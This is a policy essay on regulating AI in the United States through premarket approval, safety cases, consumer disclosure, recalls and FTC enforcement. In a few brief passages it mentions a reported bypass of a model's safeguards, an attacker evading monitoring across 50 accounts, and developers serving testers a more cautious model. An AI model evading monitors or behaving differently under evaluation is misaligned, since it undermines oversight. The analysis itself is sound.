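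The scheme works less well for catastrophes, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A start-up worth $200 million has no more reason to avoid a $1 billion disaster than a $200 million one. A pedestrian injured by a bad robot is also worse off than before if the agency has certified it. Scherer's proposal therefore fits products that cause frequent, limited injuries, and it would matter more if Congress made it easier to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make suing easier.

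In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The licence would cover the company and its procedures, whereas the FDA decides on each product and can refuse a device even from a company with an excellent record.

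The senators' later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require less. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

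Unlike premarket approval, the bill does not require a model to pass a test before release. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, but release would not depend on the findings. The bill also does not define participation or set a deadline for officials to finish testing. A developer could argue that it had complied once it handed over its model, and release it the next day. An official could reply that participation lasts until the tests are complete, and hold the model for months. Congress would need to settle what participation means before passing the bill, because otherwise a court would have to.

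The programme is meant to give Congress evidence. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing, and update the recommendation every year. The programme would end after seven years. In September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

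The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. The bill sets no maximum, but a developer earning $50 million a day from a new model could pay the minimum and keep selling. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would allow civil penalties of up to $20 million a day. A fine of that size would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

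Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. In June, Gottheimer had complained in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order's voluntary review "lacks real teeth". The bill would make a review compulsory. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, developers would have to give the NSA full access to evaluate powerful models before release for their possible use in cyberattacks or in developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills mentions no power for the NSA to refuse a release, so on that description the bill requires testing before release but not approval.

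Senate negotiators considered a stronger power that month, the power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce secretary could also have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A blocking power still differs from premarket approval because developers can release a model unless officials intervene, rather than having to wait for permission.

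The federal government has already taken a general-purpose model off the market in practice, using export law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their hacking abilities. Mills explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after exempting about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the controls on one of the models.

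A premarket review might have found the weakness before customers depended on the models, and a statute would have specified what Anthropic had to prove and how it could appeal. LawAI has objected to the government using "potentially legally questionable authorities" not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. The June episode makes that objection more persuasive. Even without an approval law, the government may still interfere with releases.

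### Where a general-purpose model differs from a device

IDx-DR did only one task, so researchers could compare its answers with those of eye specialists and count the mistakes. A general-purpose model drafts letters, writes software, tutors children and answers medical questions, and its developer cannot list all its uses, let alone measure the benefit of each. The House bills would have auditors weigh benefit against risk, as the FDA does, but the FDA does this for a stated use and with data on both.

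*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the FDA's approach carries over best to particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and does what its maker promises. It warns that identifying every possible harm from the underlying models in advance may be impossible, and that the rules limiting systemic risk in banking may be a better guide for regulating them. The study takes no position on whether the country needs a new agency.

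The institute still sees much to copy. It thinks a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because the company needs its approval. Once a product is on sale, the FDA has less power and a worse record. Approval also produces knowledge. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. AI developers already test their models heavily, so the gain in knowledge would be smaller, but an approval rule would determine which tests they ran and who saw the results.

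An AI model also has to withstand deliberate misuse. Device trials mostly test whether a product works for clinicians who are trying to use it properly. Even then, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls* estimated that incorrect use was associated with about three times the recall rate, though the data did not quite rule out no difference. An AI model most needs testing against people who spend weeks looking for a way past its safeguards, and a regulator would learn little about them from a sample of ordinary users.

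Approval before release is also difficult because AI models change often. A change control plan could cover small updates, such as better Spanish or shorter answers, if the developer reran a fixed set of hacking and biology tests each time. It could not cover a new, larger model, because neither the company nor the regulator knows what abilities will emerge until training is under way.

The 510(k) route would be worse. Suppose a regulator treated each new model as equivalent to the last one if it scored no more than 20 percent higher on a hacking test. After five generations, the newest model could score about two and a half times as high as the first, and nobody would have reviewed the whole increase. An AI regulator should therefore compare every model with a fixed standard.

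A model may also cause harm before it is released. The July attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test, so a rule that applied at the point of sale would not have prevented it. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill has this gap, because it defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

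Medical regulation offers a partial answer, because a company needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board before it tries a high-risk experimental device on patients. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to get permission before giving a powerful model access to the developer's own network, or running 1,200 copies of it on a hacking exercise. Such a rule would be more intrusive than anything the FDA does, because it would cover ordinary work inside the laboratory, but the July incident is a good argument for it.

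### What the regulator could approve instead

One reply to these difficulties is to require approval for uses of AI rather than for models. A hospital that wanted AI to decide which emergency patients to see first would need an approved product, whichever model it ran on. The FDA already works this way. The approach also helps protect people who never chose the system, such as the hospital's patients. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of AI, often organisations that buy it, from the people they use it on, who usually have less power.

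Approval before release works where an identifiable institution uses a system for a specific purpose. It does little about a person who asks an ordinary chatbot a medical question at home, and it does nothing to stop criminals, who won't apply for approval, from using AI to attack a water company.

A second option is to require approval only for models above a threshold of capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with tests that a model had to pass before deployment. Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that developers need a licence to deploy frontier models widely, and possibly to develop them.

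A threshold would exempt most developers from approval, which addresses much of the complaint about burden. It needs to be based on a direct test of the dangerous ability, because computing power is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Regulators would also need a policy for models that exceed the threshold. Banning such a model would prevent all its good uses, but allowing its release would require the regulator to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

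A safety case is a way of making that judgement. The developer writes a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting, with evidence for each step, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. For a model with strong hacking skills, the argument might run as follows.

1. The model can break into a copy of a utility's network, so its lack of ability offers no protection.
2. Its safeguards refuse such requests in 999 of 1,000 attempts by expert testers.
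3. Monitoring detects most of the attempts that get through and closes the accounts responsible within an hour.
4. An intruder would need about two days to do serious damage.
5. The model's weights are secure, so nobody can run it without the safeguards and the monitoring.

A regulator might accept the second step of the developer's argument but challenge the third by asking what happens when an attacker spreads the work over 50 accounts. The developer then has to improve the monitoring or restrict access. This approach suits AI because the argument can change with the technology, and because the developer can write an argument for internal use as well as for release.

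Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as paperwork. A regulator would get the same kind of document from an AI developer if it had no engineers able to challenge the developer.

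The three approaches work better together. A capability threshold can select the few models that need approval, and their developers can submit safety cases. Existing regulators such as the FDA, which know their own fields, can keep handling approval by use.

### Wrongful approval against delay

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson call AI licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They worry that screening for the rare harmful model would delay or block every good one. The AI Now Institute supports part of this criticism, since it regards the FDA as a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. Large companies can bear the delay and legal fees more easily than small ones, which may help explain why Microsoft lobbied for licensing and Altman recommended it.

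How the two kinds of mistake compare depends on the numbers. In this invented example, developers submit 50 models for approval. One is bad and would cause $50 billion of harm if released, roughly the value the Department of Transportation would put on 3,800 deaths. Review delays each model by three months and has a 50 percent chance of catching the bad one. Each month without a good model costs its users $100 million, a modest figure because they can keep using the previous model.

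Review then prevents an expected $25 billion of harm (half of $50 billion). It delays 49 good models for three months each, at a cost of $14.7 billion. Approval therefore has an expected net benefit of about $10 billion. Changing any single assumption far enough reverses the result.

| Assumption | Starting value | Delay costs more if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models that are bad | 1 in 50 | below about 1 in 84 |
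| Harm from a bad model | $50 billion | below about $29 billion |
| Chance that review catches it | 50 percent | below about 29 percent |
| Length of review | 3 months | above about 5 months |
| Monthly cost of delaying a good model | $100 million | above about $170 million |

A regulator can make its reviews faster and better by hiring well. Officials still tend to delay, because the public blames them for approving a harmful product but seldom hears about a useful one that came late. A legal deadline would help, though an understaffed office might meet it by approving products it hadn't properly reviewed.

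The disagreement comes from the first row, the share of models that are bad. Nobody knows whether it is 1 in 50 or 1 in 500, and several years without a serious incident would do little to settle the question. If it is 1 in 50, requiring approval for every model would prevent at least as much harm as the delay caused, but if it is 1 in 500, the delay would cause about six times as much harm as approval prevented.

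This uncertainty matters much less if the review is targeted. Suppose a quick capability test clears 40 of the 50 models and sends the other 10, including the bad one, to full review. The delay then costs $2.7 billion, and the benefit is still $25 billion. Reviewing only those 10 would be worthwhile as long as at least 1 model in about 420 was bad. If the quick test had a one in five chance of missing the bad model, the expected benefit would fall to $20 billion, still far more than the cost. This is a strong argument for a capability threshold over a rule covering every model.

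The example so far assumes that a bad model, once released, does its full harm. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. If monitoring after release would prevent half the harm, reviewing all 50 models would save only $12.5 billion, less than the $14.7 billion that delay would cost. Reviewing only the 10 most capable models would still save more than it cost.

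Developers who publish their models' weights cannot do this, because other people keep the copies they have downloaded. Approval before release is therefore more useful for such models than for those that stay on a company's servers. It is also harder to apply to them, since many of the best come from China and their developers need no American licence to publish online. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from using such models, according to Mills. Everyone else could still download them, so if American regulators refused to approve a model and a foreign developer published one with the same dangerous ability six months later, the refusal would have given defenders six months to prepare.

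## Informing consumers

A regulator can keep a product off the market by refusing to approve it. A body without that power can still tell people what it knows about the product and let them choose. This can reduce harm because buyers may switch to something safer, and makers may improve their products to keep customers.

Suppose a chatbot gives a 12-year-old dangerous dieting advice. A public body could respond with any of four tools.

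| Tool | What it needs | How the harm could change a purchase | How the harm could change the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint database | People who know where to report, and a record of the product and version | Another parent or a journalist finds the reports | The maker sees a cluster of reports and repairs the fault |
| Warning about a named product | Staff who can confirm the fault, and legal freedom to name the maker | Parents hear the news and delete the app | The maker repairs the fault so that the body will withdraw the warning |
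| Rating or label | A test that treats all products alike and predicts real harm | Parents choose a chatbot with a better score | Makers with poor scores try to raise them |
| General education | A lesson that people remember when they need it | Parents become warier of all chatbots | Hardly at all, because no particular maker loses customers |

### Complaints

In 2008 Congress ordered the CPSC to build a public database of reports about harmful products, and SaferProducts.gov opened in 2011. According to the CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency normally has five business days to check that a report is complete and send it to the manufacturer. Ten business days later it publishes the report, along with any comment from the manufacturer. It does not first establish that the product caused the injury. It doesn't publish anonymous reports, and it delays the others only to correct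 a material inaccuracy.

The CPSC's 2026 *Supporting Statement* estimates that the agency receives about 10,100 reports a year, about 7,600 of them through the website. The agency also receives about 2,600 comments from manufacturers and about 190 claims of material inaccuracy each year. That is roughly two claims for every 100 reports, which suggests that false reports are not a large problem, although manufacturers may not contest them all.

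The bigger problem is that few people use the site. The Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports and Safe Infant Sleep (2026), in joint comments on the *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database*, note that emergency departments treat more than 70,000 injuries a year to young children from nursery products alone. The groups want a prominent link on the CPSC's home page, because parents now have to click through several menus to reach the database. They also want reporting tools on retailers' sites. When the Government Accountability Office had consumers try the site for a 2013 review, none of them had heard of it, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Triple Threat?*. GAO reported that some thought it would list safe products.

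A complaint database for AI could avoid some of these problems with a report button inside each chatbot, which would also record the version automatically. Without the version, readers couldn't tell whether the maker had already fixed the fault. To compare products, they would also need to know how many people use each one. If one chatbot has 100 million users and 500 complaints, and another has 1 million users and 50 complaints, the second has ten times the complaint rate.

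There is good evidence that published complaints can affect what people buy. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published complaints about banks since 2013. Dou and Roh, in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, found that after publication began, mortgage applications fell more at banks with more mortgage complaints. The effect was stronger where consumers were more sophisticated and lenders competed harder, so people with less knowledge or less choice probably gained less.

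The database can inform borrowers who never open it. Dou and Roh explain on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that consumer groups and researchers can search it and pass on what they find. Such intermediaries would matter even more for AI, because a family that compares lenders before taking on a mortgage may not research a free app at all.

### Warnings and section 6(b)

A complaint can go online in about 15 business days because Congress exempted the database from section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, as the CPSC explained in its 2010 rule. Section 6(b) normally applies when the agency wants to issue its own warning naming a product. Its text, in the U.S. Code under *Public disclosure of information*, sets out the following steps.

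1. The CPSC sends the manufacturer a summary of what it plans to publish, at least 15 days in advance.
2. The manufacturer can comment.
3. The CPSC takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate, that publishing it is fair in the circumstances, and that doing so serves the purposes of the Act.
4. If the manufacturer says a document is inaccurate and the CPSC still wants to publish it, the agency gives at least five more days' notice.
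5. During that time the manufacturer can ask a court to block publication. The court may do so if the agency has not taken the reasonable steps.

A disputed warning therefore takes at least 20 days, unless the CPSC publishes a finding that public health and safety require less notice. The agency can also skip the procedure if it has reasonable cause to believe that a product violates a safety rule. The process can also take longer. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that section 6(b) also covers freedom-of-information requests, and notice and comment for these requests usually takes 30 to 60 days, according to the CPSC's *CPSA Section 6(b) Fact Sheet*.

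Consumer Reports (2023), in *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act*, argues for repealing Section 6(b). Its main example is the Rock 'n Play, a sloping infant sleeper made by Fisher-Price. By 2017 the CPSC knew of at least 14 deaths connected to it. In May 2018 the agency issued a warning about inclined sleepers in general, without naming the product. It later sent protected data to Consumer Reports by mistake, and the magazine published its findings on 8 April 2019. Four days later Fisher-Price and the CPSC announced a recall of 4.7 million sleepers, citing more than 30 deaths. Consumer Reports also points out that NHTSA can warn drivers about a car without waiting for the manufacturer's comments.

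The case for section 6(b) starts with companies' duty to tell the CPSC about products that might be dangerous, often before anyone knows whether they are. *Consumer Product Safety Act, Section 6(b)* (2020), a fact sheet on the law firm Mintz's website, argues that companies report more freely if the agency will not publish their early suspicions. It adds that a false warning can ruin a small firm, and that the CPSC decides what to publish and can shorten the wait. On that view, the agency was to blame for any delay over the Rock 'n Play.

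Manufacturers have no general veto over the release of information, as Mintz says. Gregg overstates their power in *Delay and Secrecy*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, by describing the law as letting the manufacturer agree to the release. Manufacturers have something closer to a veto over information they reported themselves, though. The CPSC can publish it only in certain circumstances, such as when the manufacturer consents, when the agency has taken formal action or accepted a remedy, or when the agency makes a public health finding.

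The CPSC proposed loosening its rules under section 6(b) in 2014, revised the proposal in 2023 and withdrew it in August 2025. In the withdrawal notice, *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), the agency said it did not see the law as a bar to disclosure. The CPSC (2026) later cited as proof a record number of warnings issued without the company's cooperation. It issued about 120 in 2025, according to figures in Product Safety Letter's *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025* (2026).

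That record shows that a willing agency can issue many warnings, but not how long each warning took or what happens when a large manufacturer hires lawyers to contest every sentence of one.

A 20-day wait would be a worse fit for AI. A developer could update a chatbot twice in that time, so the warning might describe a version that nobody still used. But some notice is useful, because a screenshot of a harmful answer is easy to fake and the developer can check it against its logs. Two or three days' notice would probably be enough, with the developer allowed to publish a reply next to the warning and the body required to retract mistakes as prominently as it made them. Section 6(b) already requires such retractions.

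The argument that secrecy encourages companies to report supports secrecy only for what they report. An AI body could withhold developers' confidential incident reports for a time but quickly publish its own test results and complaints from the public.

### Ratings and independent tests

The best-known government rating is NHTSA's five-star score for new cars. The agency buys cars, crashes them in a fixed set of tests and measures the forces on dummies. Originally, five stars in the frontal test meant a 10 percent or lower chance of serious injury in that kind of crash. The law requires the stars to appear on the window sticker, so buyers see them without having to look them up.

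Manufacturers responded by building cars that did well in the tests. By the mid-2000s the great majority of new cars earned four or five stars. This was good for safety, but buyers could learn little from the ratings. NHTSA introduced harder tests for the 2011 model year.

Consumer Reports also buys the products it tests, and it relies on members rather than advertising. It can choose new tests without a government procedure, but people have to seek out the results, and only paying members can see the fullest ones. It showed its advantage in speed in May 2018, when it declined to recommend Tesla's Model 3 because the car took 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Tesla changed the braking software remotely, and about a week later the same car stopped in 133 feet. Consumer Reports then recommended the Model 3.

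AI developers can repair faults in the same way, and a repair prompted by a bad rating protects users who never saw the rating. But a developer can make a product worse just as quickly. A tester would also need to use ordinary accounts that don't identify it, because a developer that recognised the tester could give it a more cautious version of the model.

### What the AI proposals offer

Congress has considered several provisions for informing consumers about AI, most of which would describe AI systems rather than rate them. Republican Senator John Thune and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed general consumer education in the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312). The Commerce secretary would have appointed an unpaid working group of up to 15 people, including consumer advocates, AI companies and marketing professionals. The group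 would have recommended voluntary education programmes for companies, on subjects such as the limits of AI systems and how to tell people they are dealing with one. It would have closed two years after enactment. A Senate committee approved a version of the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Such a working group could have produced good leaflets. Some of its topics, such as "emergency fallback scenarios", suit a driverless car better than a chatbot. It would have had no complaints to analyse or products to warn about, and companies could have ignored its recommendations.

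Senator Ron Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* would have the FTC run a searchable public repository of automated systems used in important decisions, such as those about loans, jobs and housing. Each entry would include:

- the company and the decision that the system helps make;
- uses that the company prohibits;
- the sources of the data, as far as possible;
- the types of measurement that the company uses to judge performance;
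- a link to any page on how to contest a decision or opt out.

The FTC would update the repository every quarter. An entry would list how a company measures its system but not the results, so a reader might learn that a lender tracks its error rate but not what the rate is. The bill also requires the FTC to consider how to minimise commercial risk to the companies. Wyden's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* keeps a repository, but LegiScan lists no action on it after its referral to committee in June 2025.

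The link for contesting decisions may be the most useful part, because a job applicant can't choose the software an employer uses to screen applications but can ask for the decision to be reviewed.

A 2026 bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs covers foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products run. FedScoop reported in *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules requiring developers to publish information about training data, computing power, the model's purposes and its unintended consequences. Developers would also have to explain the precautions built into their models for risky subjects, including health care and elections. Fully open-source models would be exempt. The FTC would enforce the rules under its power over unfair or deceptive practices, after giving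 the company at least two weeks' notice.

Few parents could choose a chatbot by comparing training data, but a consumer group could use the information to decide what to test, and could check whether the promised precautions worked.

Consumer Reports' *CR Publishes Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations* would also require companies to tell people when an algorithm helps make a consequential decision about them, and to explain a refusal clearly enough for them to spot errors in the data. It says companies should not use systems for these decisions if they are too complex to explain. Consumer Reports also wants approved researchers to have access to the algorithms used for such decisions, independent tests before and after deployment, and evidence for companies' marketing claims. These proposals would give people more information they could act on than the bills would, and some would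 also regulate what companies may sell.

None of these proposals creates an AI version of SaferProducts.gov or has an agency warn the public about named AI products, as the CPSC does for household goods. The CPSC might cover some physical AI products. In March 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act* said the agency should educate the public about AI hazards as they become apparent. Boyle was particularly worried about toys that imitate companionship. Such toys are plainly consumer products, but it is less clear whether a chatbot on a website is one.

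### Evidence on disclosure

Advocates of disclosure often cite restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In 1998, the county began requiring inspectors to issue letter grades, which restaurants had to post in their windows once their city adopted the rule. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used the different adoption dates and compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They found that inspection scores rose and that revenue grew by about 6 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

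Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader overturned the illness result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They collected more years of hospital data and added illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

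The re-analysis covered only illness, so diners may still have responded to the restaurant grades. But a change in what people buy does not prove they are safer, and higher scores may partly reflect lenient inspectors. An AI body should therefore measure injuries or losses as well as whether people notice its labels.

Experiments on AI disclosure show that people can believe a label without it changing how they respond to the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy to read. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made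 no significant difference to how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

In a field experiment for *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot sold as much as skilled staff when customers didn't know it was a chatbot. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80 percent. Customers were reacting to the seller rather than the loan, since the disclosure included no information about whether the loan was a good one. People may be more used to chatbots now, so the effect may be smaller today.

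Research on financial education is the closest guide to how well general consumer education about AI would work. Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer pooled 201 studies in *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (2014) and calculated that education explained only 0.1 percent of the variation in what people did with their money. Tim Kaiser and colleagues limited their analysis to 76 randomised experiments in *Financial Education Affects Financial Knowledge and Downstream Behaviors* (2022) and found larger benefits. Education seems worth trying if it is cheap, but not as a replacement for the other tools.

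### What could go on a chatbot's label

"Safe for children" would be dishonest on any chatbot's label, because nobody can test every conversation. An honest label for an invented chatbot might read like this:

- For ages 13 and over. Stores conversations for 30 days.
- Version of 1 November 2026, new account, standard settings: dangerous advice in 6 of 1,000 test conversations about dieting.
- Not tested: conversations longer than 30 minutes, or accounts that remember earlier conversations.
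- Scan this code for results on the current version, or to report a problem.

The first line describes company policies, which can stay the same from one update to the next. The test result applies only to one version under stated conditions. Even for that version it is approximate, since 6 failures in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2 and 1.3 percent.

Repeating the test after each update would help only if the tester ran enough conversations. If an update doubled the true failure rate from 0.6 to 1.2 percent, the tester could expect about 12 failures in 1,000 conversations instead of 6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 10,000 conversations, the expected number would rise from 60 to 120, and the tester would almost certainly notice. Software can run most of the test, so 10,000 conversations would be practical. The tester should keep some questions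 secret and replace them regularly, or developers will train their models to pass.

Differences between users are harder to deal with. A chatbot that has stored details of a teenager's low moods may answer differently from one that a tester has just started using. Testers can imitate a few types of user over several weeks, but a label has room for only one or two results. Companies also build products on other companies' models and add their own instructions, so the label would have to describe the finished product rather than the underlying model.

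The code on the label addresses the problem of updates by linking to a chatbot's latest results. The Federal Communications Commission approved a similar design in 2024 for internet-connected household devices, with a mark on the box and a code that links to current security information. Most shoppers will not scan the chatbot code, but consumer groups, schools and app stores could, and they could stop recommending a chatbot whose latest results were poor or missing.

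### Harm to other people

A label works best when the person who reads it is also the person at risk. A parent who learns that a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice has a strong reason to avoid it, but a company buying an AI agent has less reason to avoid harm to strangers. Suppose a safer agent costs $20,000 a year more and would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, only $5,000 of which would fall on the buyer. The extra spending would be worthwhile for society, but a buyer who considered only its own costs would choose the cheaper agent, however clear the label.

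Car safety ratings have had the same gap. For decades, NHTSA's star ratings measured only how well cars protect the people inside them, and the agency decided only in 2024 to add a test of pedestrian protection.

Some buyers care about how their purchases affect strangers. When Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, put Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American grocery stores, sales rose by almost 10 percent. Government purchasers can also insist on safety for the public's sake, and companies may worry about lawsuits. But a 10 percent shift in sales leaves most of the market unchanged, and a single careless or malicious customer could cause a catastrophe.

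The label would also help malicious customers find models that suit them. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with far more malicious requests than the American models did. That finding could lead a fraudster to choose the model for the same reason a hospital would avoid it. The label would not protect the fraudster's victims, because they have no say in which model the fraudster uses.

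## Enforcement: corrective orders, recalls and penalties

A regulator can still act against the developer of a dangerous model when a label would not protect the model's victims. It has to detect the problem, investigate it, order a correction, penalise a company that refuses, and defend its order in court. Failure at one step can make the others ineffective. For example, a huge fine achieves little if nobody finds the violation, and even a sensible order is of little use if it takes four years to obtain.

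### How the CPSC gets products recalled

The CPSC depends heavily on companies to report defects in their own products. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the agency immediately when they have information reasonably suggesting that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that isn't sure can investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days.

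CPSC staff then ask for complaints, test results and samples, and judge how serious the hazard is. In nearly all cases the company and the agency negotiate a recall, and the company offers a repair, a replacement or a refund. Under the Fast Track programme, a company that is ready to start its recall within 20 working days of reporting avoids a preliminary finding that its product is hazardous. This gives the company a reason to agree to a recall early, because injured customers could cite such a finding in a lawsuit.

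A company that refuses a recall can delay it for years. In July 2021 the CPSC began a case to make Amazon responsible for recalling more than 400,000 products that other companies had sold through its warehouses, including carbon monoxide alarms that didn't sound and hair dryers without protection against electric shock. The commissioners ruled against Amazon in July 2024 and issued a final order in January 2025. Amazon sued to overturn it in March 2025. Amazon had stopped selling the products and given buyers credits early on, which limited the harm from the delay. An AI developer could release several generations of a model during a dispute that long.

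Most companies give in sooner, partly because the agency can embarrass them. In April 2021 the CPSC warned families to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill after a child's death. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but agreed less than three weeks later to recall about 125,000 treadmills. In January 2023 it paid a $19 million penalty for reporting the hazard late and distributing recalled treadmills. The treadmills cost about $4,300 each, so the penalty was less than 4 percent of what customers had paid for them.

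A later case is closer to AI because it involved a software update. Fitbit, which Google owns, received reports that its Ionic smartwatch was overheating and burning people. It released an update in early 2020 to reduce the problem, but reports of burns continued and Fitbit did not tell the CPSC promptly. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $12.25 million. AI developers will also be tempted to treat an update as sufficient, so a reporting duty should apply even when the company believes it has fixed the fault.

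Since 2022 the CPSC has been able to seek at most $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series of violations. Peloton paid more because its penalty covered two kinds of violation. Prosecutors can also charge individuals. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report dehumidifiers that caught fire, the first such conviction of individuals under the Act. In June 2025 a judge sentenced each to more than three years in prison. Executives are likely to take a prison sentence more seriously than a $12 million penalty against a company of Google's size.

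### The FTC's AI cases

The FTC already brings cases against AI companies under a 1914 statute that forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

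Companies have no general duty to report their own misleading claims, so the FTC learns about them from complaints, competitors and its own staff. It can then demand documents and testimony. It can also study an industry without accusing anyone, as it did in September 2025 when it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children.

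In one deception case, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general text in independent testing because Workado had trained it mostly on academic writing. Workado paid no fine, but under an order that became final in August 2025, it must have reliable evidence for any such claim, keep that evidence, write to its customers about the case and send the FTC compliance reports.

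The lack of a fine is normal, because the FTC usually cannot seek civil penalties for a first deceptive or unfair act. It can seek up to $53,088 per violation (2025 scale) if a company breaks an order or a specific rule. A developer caught misleading customers for the first time could therefore mainly have to promise not to do it again.

The ban on unfair practices covers more than the ban on deceptive ones, because a company can treat people unfairly without lying to them. In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. An order to delete an algorithm is about as close as the FTC has come to recalling an AI product.

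But the outcome under a standard this broad depends on who applies it. In 2024 the FTC took action against Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce detailed fake reviews, arguing that supplying such a tool was itself unfair. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside, though neither the tool nor the statute had changed. It found that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

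### Emergency orders in the House bills

The main House bills of July 2026 would let a cabinet secretary stop a model within hours. They differ on when the secretary could act and how a company could challenge the decision.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
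| Who can receive one | Any frontier developer | Companies that host a model built with over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| How long it lasts | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable | No limit |
| Appeal to the department | Hearing requested within 10 days, decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days |
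| Appeal to a court | After a final order | Within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty for defiance | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |

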